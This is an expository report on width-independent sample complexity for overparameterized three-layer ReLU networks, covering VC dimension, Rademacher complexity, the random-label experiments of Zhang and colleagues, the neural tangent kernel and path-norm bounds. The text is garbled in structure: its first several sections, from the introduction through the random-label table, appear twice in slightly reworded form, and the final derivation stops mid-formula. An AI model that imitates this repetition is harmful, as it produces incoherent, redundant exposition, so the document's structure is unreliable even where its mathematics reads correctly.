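# Sample complexity of overparameterized three-layer networks that does not depend on width

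## Counting examples and counting parameters

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples, with the aim that the network will also be right about new examples. A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than training examples, as many networks in practical use do. These networks often predict well, although traditional statistics gives good reason to expect them not to, because a function flexible enough to fit anything can fit chance details of its training data as easily as the underlying pattern.

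One family of theorems explains part of this for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers and an output layer. In these theorems, the number of examples sufficient for learning depends on how complicated the function to be learned is. The width of the trained network, meaning the number of neurons in a hidden layer, affects that number only logarithmically or not at all. *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang, 2018; presented at NeurIPS 2019) proves the central result. The result surprised people because of what the older theory requires.

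### The learning problem

Each example is a pair $(x,y)$. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and the label $y$ is the right answer, such as what the image shows. An unknown probability distribution $\mathcal D$ generates the pairs independently of each other. A loss function $\ell(F(x),y)$ measures how bad the prediction $F(x)$ is when the answer is $y$; for classification it might simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two averages of the loss matter:

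$$R(F)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(F(x),y)],\qquad \hat R(F)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(F(x_i),y_i).$$

The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the training risk is the average loss on the $N$ training examples. We want the population risk to be small but can only compute the training risk. The difference between them is the generalization gap.

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples that suffices to reach a stated error. In the standard definition (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning*, 2014), the accuracy $\varepsilon$ is how much the learner's risk may exceed the benchmark, and $\delta$ is the probability with which the learner may miss that accuracy. Some chance of failure is unavoidable, since an unlucky sample could contain the same input over and over. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution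 $\mathcal D$.

If some function in a chosen class fits the data perfectly, the learner can aim for a risk near zero, but usually nobody knows in advance whether such a function exists. Agnostic learning drops this assumption and requires only a risk of at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$, where the benchmark OPT is the lowest population risk of any function in the class. For example, if the best function in the class is wrong 20% of the time and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agnostic learner succeeds if it is wrong at most 21% of the time.

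The second relaxation, which matters more for this subject, is to allow improper learning. Whereas a proper learner must output a member of the benchmark class, an improper learner may output something else, provided its risk is low enough. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prefer the term "representation independent" to "improper". The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues is agnostic and improper. Its benchmark class consists of small networks with smooth activation functions, and the learner network is a much larger one of a different type.

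That larger network is a three-layer ReLU network. ReLU is the function $\sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With $m_1$ neurons in the first hidden layer, $m_2$ in the second and a single output, the network computes

$$F(x)=a^\top\sigma\big(V\,\sigma(Wx+b_1)+b_2\big)+c.$$

Here $W$ is an $m_1\times d$ matrix of weights, $V$ is an $m_2\times m_1$ matrix, $a$ is a vector of $m_2$ output weights, and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$ are offsets, or biases. The number of parameters is therefore

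$$P=m_1d+m_1+m_1m_2+m_2+m_2+1.$$

When the network is wide the product $m_1m_2$ swamps everything else, so doubling both widths roughly quadruples the count.

In this report, a "three-layer network" always has two hidden layers. Some authors count the input as a layer, so their three-layer networks have only one hidden layer.

### What the classical theory requires

The simplest learning rule is empirical risk minimization: pick the function in the class with the lowest training risk. It works whenever the training risk is close to the population risk for *every* function in the class at once, a property with the name uniform convergence. Suppose the two risks differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ across the class. Let $\hat F$ be the function with the lowest training risk and $F^*$ the one with the lowest population risk. Then

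$$R(\hat F)\le \hat R(\hat F)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le \hat R(F^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le R(F^*)+\varepsilon.$$

For a finite class, the number of examples needed for uniform convergence grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. This gives a crude bound for neural networks, because a computer stores each parameter in, say, 64 bits, so $P$ parameters can take at most $2^{64P}$ settings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that about $128P/\varepsilon^2$ examples, plus a small term for $\delta$, are enough. The bound is unsatisfying because it depends on how many bits the computer uses for each parameter, but it shows why parameter counts appear in sample size bounds.

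The better tool is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of functions that output yes or no *shatters* a set of points if every yes-or-no labeling of those points is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. For example, intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because they can shatter two points but never three, since no interval contains the outer two points without the middle one.

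If the class has VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, then agnostic learning takes

$$N=\Theta\!\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples, where $\Theta$ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. The result took a while to reach this form. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces it from Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974, through Haussler's general framework of 1992, to Talagrand, who removed a stray logarithm in 1994. Refinements continue. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found a learner with the best possible dependence on OPT as well: its excess risk is of order

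$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{OPT}\,(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta))}{N}}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

When OPT is zero, the first term vanishes and the number of examples needed falls from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$. The matching lower bound applies to every learner, including improper ones.

The $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ in that lower bound is the VC dimension of the benchmark class, whose best member sets OPT, not of the network the learner trains. So if someone trains a huge network but only wants to do as well as the best small one, the lower bound is small. The classical theory lacks a corresponding upper bound because the usual proof needs uniform convergence over everything the learner might output.

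At fixed depth, the VC dimension of a ReLU network can grow only slightly faster than its number of parameters. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that a ReLU network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers has VC dimension at most of order $PL\log P$, and they constructed networks that reach order $PL\log(P/L)$. (They number the input as layer 0, so a network with two hidden layers has $L=3$.) Parameter counting is unreliable in general, since the one-parameter family of sine curves $\sin(\theta x)$, rounded to give yes or no, has infinite VC dimension.

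A network with $d=100$ input coordinates and two hidden layers of width 10,000 has 1,000,000 weights in the first layer, 100,000,000 in the second, and about 30,000 output weights and biases. The total is about $1.01\times10^8$ parameters, 99% of which connect the two hidden layers.

The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues comes from specially built architectures, so it does not settle the VC dimension of this one. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that a network with two hidden ReLU layers can fit any labels on any $N$ distinct points as long as $4\lfloor m_1/4\rfloor\lfloor m_2/4\rfloor\ge N$. Their construction gives each data point its own pattern of active neurons. For widths of 10,000, the condition allows 25 million points, so the VC dimension is at least 25 million. They also proved that a network of this shape cannot memorize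 every data set of more than about 200 million points, so the product of the widths determines how many points the network can memorize, up to a constant factor. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extended this to networks of adjustable depth. They showed that memorizing $N$ points that are not too close together takes a squared width times squared depth of order $N$, up to logarithms.

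The upper bound, $PL\log_2P$, is about 8 billion, ignoring constants. The classical guarantee for this network therefore requires at least on the order of 25 million examples, and perhaps billions, before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that division multiplies the number by 100.

In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) proved that every fixed feedforward architecture made of standard layers has finite agnostic sample complexity, even with no limit on the size of the weights. But the constant in their bound depends on the architecture, and they give no bound that stays fixed as the model grows. Removing the dependence on width is harder than proving that the sample complexity is finite.

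### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension takes the worst case over all possible inputs. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, which looks at the inputs actually in the sample. Toss a fair coin for each example to get random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and ask how well the best function in the class $\mathcal F$ can correlate with them:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{F\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_iF(x_i)\right].$$

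The signs are pure noise, so the value is near zero unless the class can fit noise closely.

The connection with learning is a short argument, symmetrization. Imagine a second sample of $N$ fresh examples and replace the population risk with the average loss on that sample. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the $i$-th example of one with the $i$-th of the other changes nothing on average. A swap does flip the sign of the $i$-th term in the difference between the two averages, which means one may insert random signs for free. Splitting the result into its two halves gives

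$$\mathbb E\left[\sup_{F\in\mathcal F}\big(R(F)-\hat R(F)\big)\right]\le 2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}(\ell\circ\mathcal F)\big],$$

where $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ is the class of loss values that the functions in $\mathcal F$ produce. For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ and the zero-one loss, the factor of 2 cancels and the right-hand side is the Rademacher complexity of the class itself. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, sets out this argument and the classical bound that goes with it, $\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)\le C\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{VC}}/N}$ for a universal constant $C$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ recovers the $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon^2$ rule.

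The definition of Rademacher complexity does not involve the number of parameters. If training only reaches a restricted part of the function class, one can compute the complexity of that part alone. Bounds based on the size of the weights do this, and so do the three-layer theorems.

### Networks that fit random labels

Experiments can partly answer whether real networks are restricted in some helpful way. In a test that is now a standard reference point, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*) took the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on the relabeled images, with the same settings they used for the real data. The random labels had no relation to the images, so any success on the training set had to be memorization.

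The networks memorized almost all of their training data. The table gives results without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
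| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

These networks have between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. With true labels and no regularization, it classified 59.80% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fit the training set perfectly, and its test error rose steadily toward 90% as the fraction grew. So the network was learning from the remaining signal while also memorizing the noise.

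They also showed that a network with one hidden ReLU layer and only $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line so that they land in different places, and puts one neuron's threshold just before each point. The first point then activates one neuron, the second activates two, and so on, so the equations for the output weights are triangular and can be solved one after another.

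The experiments rule out an explanation based on Rademacher complexity. A class that can match nearly every random labeling has Rademacher complexity near 1, the largest possible value for outputs of $\pm1$, which makes the bound above useless. The VC dimension doesn't explain the results either. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's output changes when one example changes. Uniform stability ignores the labels, so it has the same value for a network that generalizes and for one that has memorized noise. I think the main lesson is that no quantity that ignores the labels can explain the difference between the last two columns of the table.

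## Counting examples and counting parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the network's outputs agree with a set of examples, in the hope that the network will also be right about new examples. A network is overparameterized when it has more parameters than training examples, and many networks in practical use are. These networks often predict well, although traditional statistics gives good reason to expect them not to. A function flexible enough to fit anything can fit chance features of its training data as easily as the underlying pattern.

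One family of theorems partly explains this for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers of neurons and an output layer. In these theorems, the number of examples that suffices depends on how complicated the target function is. The width of the trained network, meaning the number of neurons in a hidden layer, affects this number only through logarithms or not at all. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) proved the central result in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019.

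### The learning problem

Each example is a pair $(x,y)$. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and the label $y$ is the right answer, such as what the image shows. An unknown probability distribution $\mathcal D$ generates the pairs independently of each other. A loss function $\ell(F(x),y)$ measures how bad the prediction $F(x)$ is when the answer is $y$; for classification it might simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two averages of the loss matter:

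$$R(F)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(F(x),y)],\qquad \hat R(F)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(F(x_i),y_i).$$

The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the training risk is the average loss on the $N$ training examples. The goal is to make the population risk small, but a learner can compute only the training risk. The difference between the two is the generalization gap.

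The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of examples that suffices to reach a stated error. The standard definition (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014, *Understanding Machine Learning*) uses two tolerances. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner's risk may be from the benchmark, and $\delta$ is the probability with which the learner may miss that accuracy. Some chance of failure is unavoidable, since an unlucky sample could contain the same input repeatedly. The guarantee must hold for every distribution $\mathcal D$.

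If some function in a chosen class fits the data perfectly, the learner can aim for a risk near zero, but usually nobody knows in advance whether such a function exists. Agnostic learning doesn't assume that it does and requires only a risk of at most $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$, where OPT is the lowest population risk of any function in the class. If the best function in the class is wrong 20% of the time, an agnostic learner with $\varepsilon=0.01$ succeeds when it is wrong at most 21% of the time.

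The second relaxation, which matters more for this subject, allows the learner to output something outside the benchmark class, provided its risk is low enough. Such a learner is called improper, while a proper learner must output a member of the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prefer the term "representation independent" to "improper". The theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues is agnostic and improper. Its benchmark class consists of small networks with smooth activation functions, and the learner is a much larger network of a different type.

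That larger network is a three-layer ReLU network. ReLU is the function $\sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. With $m_1$ neurons in the first hidden layer, $m_2$ in the second and a single output, a general network of this kind computes

$$F(x)=a^\top\sigma\big(V\,\sigma(Wx+b_1)+b_2\big)+c.$$

Here $W$ is an $m_1\times d$ matrix of weights, $V$ is an $m_2\times m_1$ matrix, $a$ is a vector of $m_2$ output weights, and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $c$ are offsets, or biases. The number of parameters is therefore

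$$P=m_1d+m_1+m_1m_2+m_2+m_2+1.$$

When the network is wide the product $m_1m_2$ swamps everything else, so doubling both widths roughly quadruples the count.

Here, a "three-layer network" always means one with two hidden layers. Some authors count the input as a layer, so they use the term for a network with only one hidden layer.

### What the classical theory requires

The simplest learning rule is empirical risk minimization: pick the function in the class with the lowest training risk. It works whenever the training risk is close to the population risk for *every* function in the class at once. This property is uniform convergence. Suppose the two risks differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ across the class. Let $\hat F$ be the function with the lowest training risk and $F^*$ the one with the lowest population risk. Then

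$$R(\hat F)\le \hat R(\hat F)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le \hat R(F^*)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\le R(F^*)+\varepsilon.$$

For a finite class, the number of examples needed for uniform convergence grows with the logarithm of the number of functions. This gives a crude bound for neural networks. If a computer stores each parameter in 64 bits, $P$ parameters can take at most $2^{64P}$ settings. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David calculate that about $128P/\varepsilon^2$ examples are then enough, plus a small term for $\delta$. It is unsatisfying that the bound depends on how many bits store each parameter, but it shows where the link between parameters and examples comes from.

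The better tool is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of functions that output yes or no *shatters* a set of points if, for every possible labeling of those points, some function in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Intervals on a line, for instance, have VC dimension 2. They can shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

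If the class has VC dimension $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, then agnostic learning takes

$$N=\Theta\!\left(\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

examples, where $\Theta$ means that upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. The result took a while to reach this form. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) traces it from Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974, through Haussler's general framework of 1992, to Talagrand, who removed a stray logarithm in 1994. Refinements continue. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, found a learner with the best possible dependence on OPT as well. Its excess risk is of order

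$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{OPT}\,(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta))}{N}}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

When OPT is zero, the first term vanishes and the sample complexity falls from order $1/\varepsilon^2$ to order $1/\varepsilon$. The matching lower bound applies to every learner, including improper ones.

The $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ in that lower bound is the VC dimension of the benchmark class, whose best member sets OPT, not of the network the learner trains. So if someone trains a huge network but only wants to do as well as the best small one, the lower bound is modest. The classical theory lacks an *upper* bound to go with it, because the usual proof needs uniform convergence over everything the learner might output.

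How large is the VC dimension of a neural network? Parameter counting is not a reliable guide in general. The one-parameter family of sine curves $\sin(\theta x)$, rounded to give yes or no, has infinite VC dimension. For ReLU networks, though, it is close to right. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with $P$ parameters and $L$ layers has VC dimension at most of order $PL\log P$, and they constructed networks that reach order $PL\log(P/L)$. (They number the input as layer 0, so a network with two hidden layers has $L=3$.)

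For example, a three-layer network with $d=100$ input coordinates and two hidden layers of width 10,000 has about $1.01\times10^8$ parameters. The first layer has 1,000,000 weights, the second has 100,000,000, and the output weights and biases add about 30,000. The weights between the two hidden layers make up 99% of the total.

Bartlett and colleagues proved their lower bound for specially built architectures, so it does not settle the VC dimension of this one. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that a network with two hidden ReLU layers can fit any labels on any $N$ distinct points as long as $4\lfloor m_1/4\rfloor\lfloor m_2/4\rfloor\ge N$. For widths of 10,000, this means the VC dimension is at least 25 million. They also proved that a network of this shape cannot memorize every data set of more than about 200 million points, so the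 product of the widths governs how many points it can memorize. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extended this to networks of adjustable depth. For points that are not too close together, a squared width times squared depth of order $N$ is enough to memorize $N$ of them, and this is optimal up to logarithms.

The upper bound, $PL\log_2P$, is about 8 billion, ignoring constants. The classical guarantee for this network therefore requires at least on the order of 25 million examples, and perhaps billions, before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$, which multiplies the figure by 100 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

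The sample complexity is still finite. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, proved that every fixed feedforward architecture made of standard layers has finite agnostic sample complexity, even with no limit on the size of the weights. But the constant in their bound depends on the architecture, and they don't give a bound that stays fixed as the network gets wider, which is harder to prove.

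### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension takes the worst case over all possible inputs. Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, which looks at the inputs actually in the sample. Toss a fair coin for each example to get random signs $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N$, each $+1$ or $-1$, and ask how well the best function in the class $\mathcal F$ can correlate with them:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{F\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_iF(x_i)\right].$$

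The signs are pure noise, so the value measures how closely the class can fit noise and is near zero if the class cannot.

The connection with learning is a short argument, symmetrization. Imagine a second sample of $N$ fresh examples and replace the population risk with the average loss on that sample. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the $i$-th example of one with the $i$-th of the other changes nothing on average. A swap does flip the sign of the $i$-th term in the difference between the two averages, which means one may insert random signs for free. Splitting the result into its two halves gives

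$$\mathbb E\left[\sup_{F\in\mathcal F}\big(R(F)-\hat R(F)\big)\right]\le 2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}(\ell\circ\mathcal F)\big],$$

where $\ell\circ\mathcal F$ is the class of loss values that the functions in $\mathcal F$ produce. For classifiers with outputs $\pm1$ and the zero-one loss, the factor of 2 cancels and the right-hand side is the expected Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ itself. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, sets out this inequality and proves a general form of the bound that goes with it, $\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)\le C\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{VC}}/N}$ for a universal constant $C$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ recovers the $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/\varepsilon^2$ rule.

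The definition of Rademacher complexity does not involve the number of parameters. If training only reaches part of the class, one can compute the complexity of that part alone. Bounds based on the size of the weights do this, and so does the three-layer theorem.

### Networks that fit random labels

Whether real networks are restricted in some helpful way is partly an empirical question. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on the scrambled data, with the same settings they used for the real data. Because the new labels were unrelated to the images, any success on the training set had to come from memorization.

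The networks memorized almost all of their training data. The results below are for training without weight decay or data augmentation, which are both commonly used to reduce overfitting. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
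| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

These networks have between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, an Inception network also reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. With true labels and no regularization, it classified 59.80% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fit the training set perfectly, and its test error rose steadily toward 90% as the fraction grew. So the network was learning whatever signal remained in the labels while also memorizing the noise.

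A class that can match nearly every random labeling has Rademacher complexity near 1, the largest possible value for outputs of $\pm1$, which makes the bound above useless. Bounds based on the VC dimension are useless for such a class too. Zhang and colleagues also rule out uniform stability as an explanation, which measures how much a training algorithm's output changes when one example changes. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish a network that generalizes from one that has memorized noise.

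Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why generalization can't be attributed to training reaching only a small part of what a network can represent, at least in the simple form of that argument. If the reachable set were small, the gap between training and test error would be small on random labels too, so training error on those labels would have been high, but it wasn't. Sterkenburg et al. also point out that the experiments do not contradict the classical theorems, whose conditions fail here. Those theorems cover the worst possible distribution, and a very rich class may still do well on the distributions that come up in practice. The experiments also leave room for bounds that depend on the labels, for instance through the trained weights.

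Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that if the labels are noisy and even the best possible predictor errs with probability $q$, a network with zero training error has a generalization gap of at least $q$, however many examples there are. A proof that an agnostic learner reaches $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ because its gap is small therefore applies only if the learner does not fit the noise exactly.

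### The small-network baseline

Suppose a small network is accurate enough. With 100 inputs and two hidden layers of width 10, a three-layer network has 1,131 parameters, about 90,000 times fewer than the wide one above. Its $PL\log_2P$ is about 34,000. Up to constants, about $34{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ examples would therefore be enough for empirical risk minimization over networks of this size to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best of them, so there would be no statistical reason to train a larger network.

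Minimizing the training risk of a small network is computationally hard in general. The risk is not a convex function of the network's weights, so a method that moves downhill can get stuck. Experiments also suggest that small networks are harder to train. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Livni and colleagues in which stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard method of training by small downhill steps) converged faster when the trained network was larger than the one that had generated the data. They also cite Arora and colleagues, who found that one can often compress a large trained network into a small one without hurting its predictions, but that training the small one directly gives worse results.

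The large network makes the search easier, so training it by SGD is feasible, but it might need more examples than the small one. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that SGD can train it with a number of examples polynomial in the size and complexity of the small network and in $1/\varepsilon$. The baseline count also depends on the small network, but "polynomial" is a looser standard, so the large network may still need more examples than the baseline.

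### Kernel methods and the neural tangent kernel

Kernel methods are an older way to learn with a huge number of parameters, and later comparisons depend on them. A kernel method uses a fixed rule to map each input to a long list of features $\phi(x)$, then learns a linear function $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$ of those features. The kernel is the inner product $K(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, which measures how similar two inputs are. Zhang and colleagues show how the kernel arises from training. If SGD starts at $w=0$, every step adds a multiple of some training example's features, so $w$ always has the form $\sum_i\alpha_i\phi(x_i)$. Fitting the labels $y$ then means solving $K\alpha=y$, where $K$ is the table of kernel values between training examples. With $N$ training examples, this gives $N$ equations in $N$ unknowns, even if there are infinitely many features. Zhang and colleagues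 solved this system on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, without preprocessing the images, and got a test error of 1.2%. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on the pixels gave a test error of 46%.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) applies this idea to neural networks. Write $\theta_0$ for all the initial random weights and $\Delta$ for the change that training makes to them. If the change is small, the network is approximately linear in it:

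$$F(x;\theta_0+\Delta)\approx F(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta_0),\Delta\rangle.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta_0)$ depends on the input and the starting weights but not on $\Delta$, so it acts as a fixed list of features, and the NTK is the kernel $K(x,x')=\langle\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta_0),\nabla_\theta F(x';\theta_0)\rangle$. In this approximation, training with a convex loss is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. But the hidden neurons don't learn new features, because the features stay fixed at their random initialization. This lowers accuracy. Allen-Zhu and colleagues quote 77% on CIFAR-10 for an infinitely wide NTK, against 96% for a ResNet, a standard deep image network.

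## Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

A bound based on the number of parameters is the same for a network with a hundred million tiny weights as for one with a hundred million large ones. But tiny weights have little effect on the output, so a network with small enough weights can't fit random signs well, however many weights it has. Norm-based bounds use this by limiting the size of the weights, measured by some norm, instead of their number.

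For linear functions, the size of the weights can bound the generalization gap regardless of the number of coordinates. If $\|w\|\le K$ and every input has length at most $B$, the gap of $x\mapsto w^\top x$ is of order $KB/\sqrt N$ for a loss that changes no faster than the prediction. Peter Bartlett gave a bound of this kind for neural networks at a conference in 1996 and then in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (1998). He took networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, which have an S-shaped activation, and required the absolute values of the weights at each neuron to add up to at most $A$. The probability of a wrong answer is then at most an error estimate from the training data plus a term that doesn't depend on the width and is of order $A^3\sqrt{\log d/N}$, up to logarithms of $A$ and $N$.

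### One hidden layer

For ReLU networks the argument is short enough to give in full. Take

$$F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

Biases fit into this form if every input gets an extra coordinate equal to 1. The path norm of the network is

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2,$$

which multiplies the size of the weights going into each neuron by the size of the weight coming out, and adds up the results. Let $\mathcal F_K$ be the class of all such networks, of any width, with $\kappa\le K$. Since $\sigma$ is the ReLU here, write $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ for the random signs in the Rademacher complexity. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, sketch the derivation before giving their own result.

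ReLU passes positive factors through, so $\sigma(w_j^\top x)=\|w_j\|\,\sigma(u_j^\top x)$, where $u_j$ is $w_j$ rescaled to length 1. The correlation of the network with the signs is therefore

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_iF(x_i)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\|w_j\|\left[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,\sigma(u_j^\top x_i)\right]\le K\sup_{\|u\|\le1}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i\,\sigma(u^\top x_i)\right|.$$

The middle expression is a weighted sum of the correlations that single neurons achieve. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most $K$, so whatever the width, the sum can't exceed $K$ times the best single correlation, which one neuron can reach if it has all the weight.

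Three routine steps remain. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, because the signs are as likely to be $\xi$ as $-\xi$. The contraction lemma, a standard result, then allows us to delete the ReLU, since a function with slope at most 1 can't increase the average correlation. That leaves a linear function, whose best correlation over $\|u\|\le1$ is the length of $\frac1N\sum_i\xi_ix_i$. The signs are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms in the expected squared length vanish and

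$$\mathbb E_\xi\left\|\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_ix_i\right\|\le\left(\sum_{i=1}^N\|x_i\|^2\right)^{1/2}\le B\sqrt N.$$

Putting the pieces together gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F_K)\le\frac{2KB}{\sqrt N}.$$

If the loss has slope at most 1, the expected generalization gap is at most twice this, so $16K^2B^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough to bring it down to $\varepsilon$. For $K=10$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 160,000 examples, regardless of the number of hidden neurons.

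The rate in $N$ can be slightly better than $N^{-1/2}$. In *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024) used a path norm as a penalty in regression with the squared loss and got an excess risk of order $N^{-(d+2)/(2d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For $d = 100$, this is about $N^{-0.505}$.

### Peeling off a second layer

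A network with two hidden layers is a sum of ReLU neurons whose inputs are themselves networks with one hidden layer:

$$F(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m_2}a_k\,\sigma(g_k(x)),\qquad g_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m_1}V_{kj}\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

Write $\pi_k=\sum_j|V_{kj}|\|w_j\|$ for the path norm of $g_k$. The path norm of the whole network is

$$\kappa=\sum_k|a_k|\,\pi_k=\sum_{k,j}|a_k|\,|V_{kj}|\,\|w_j\|,$$

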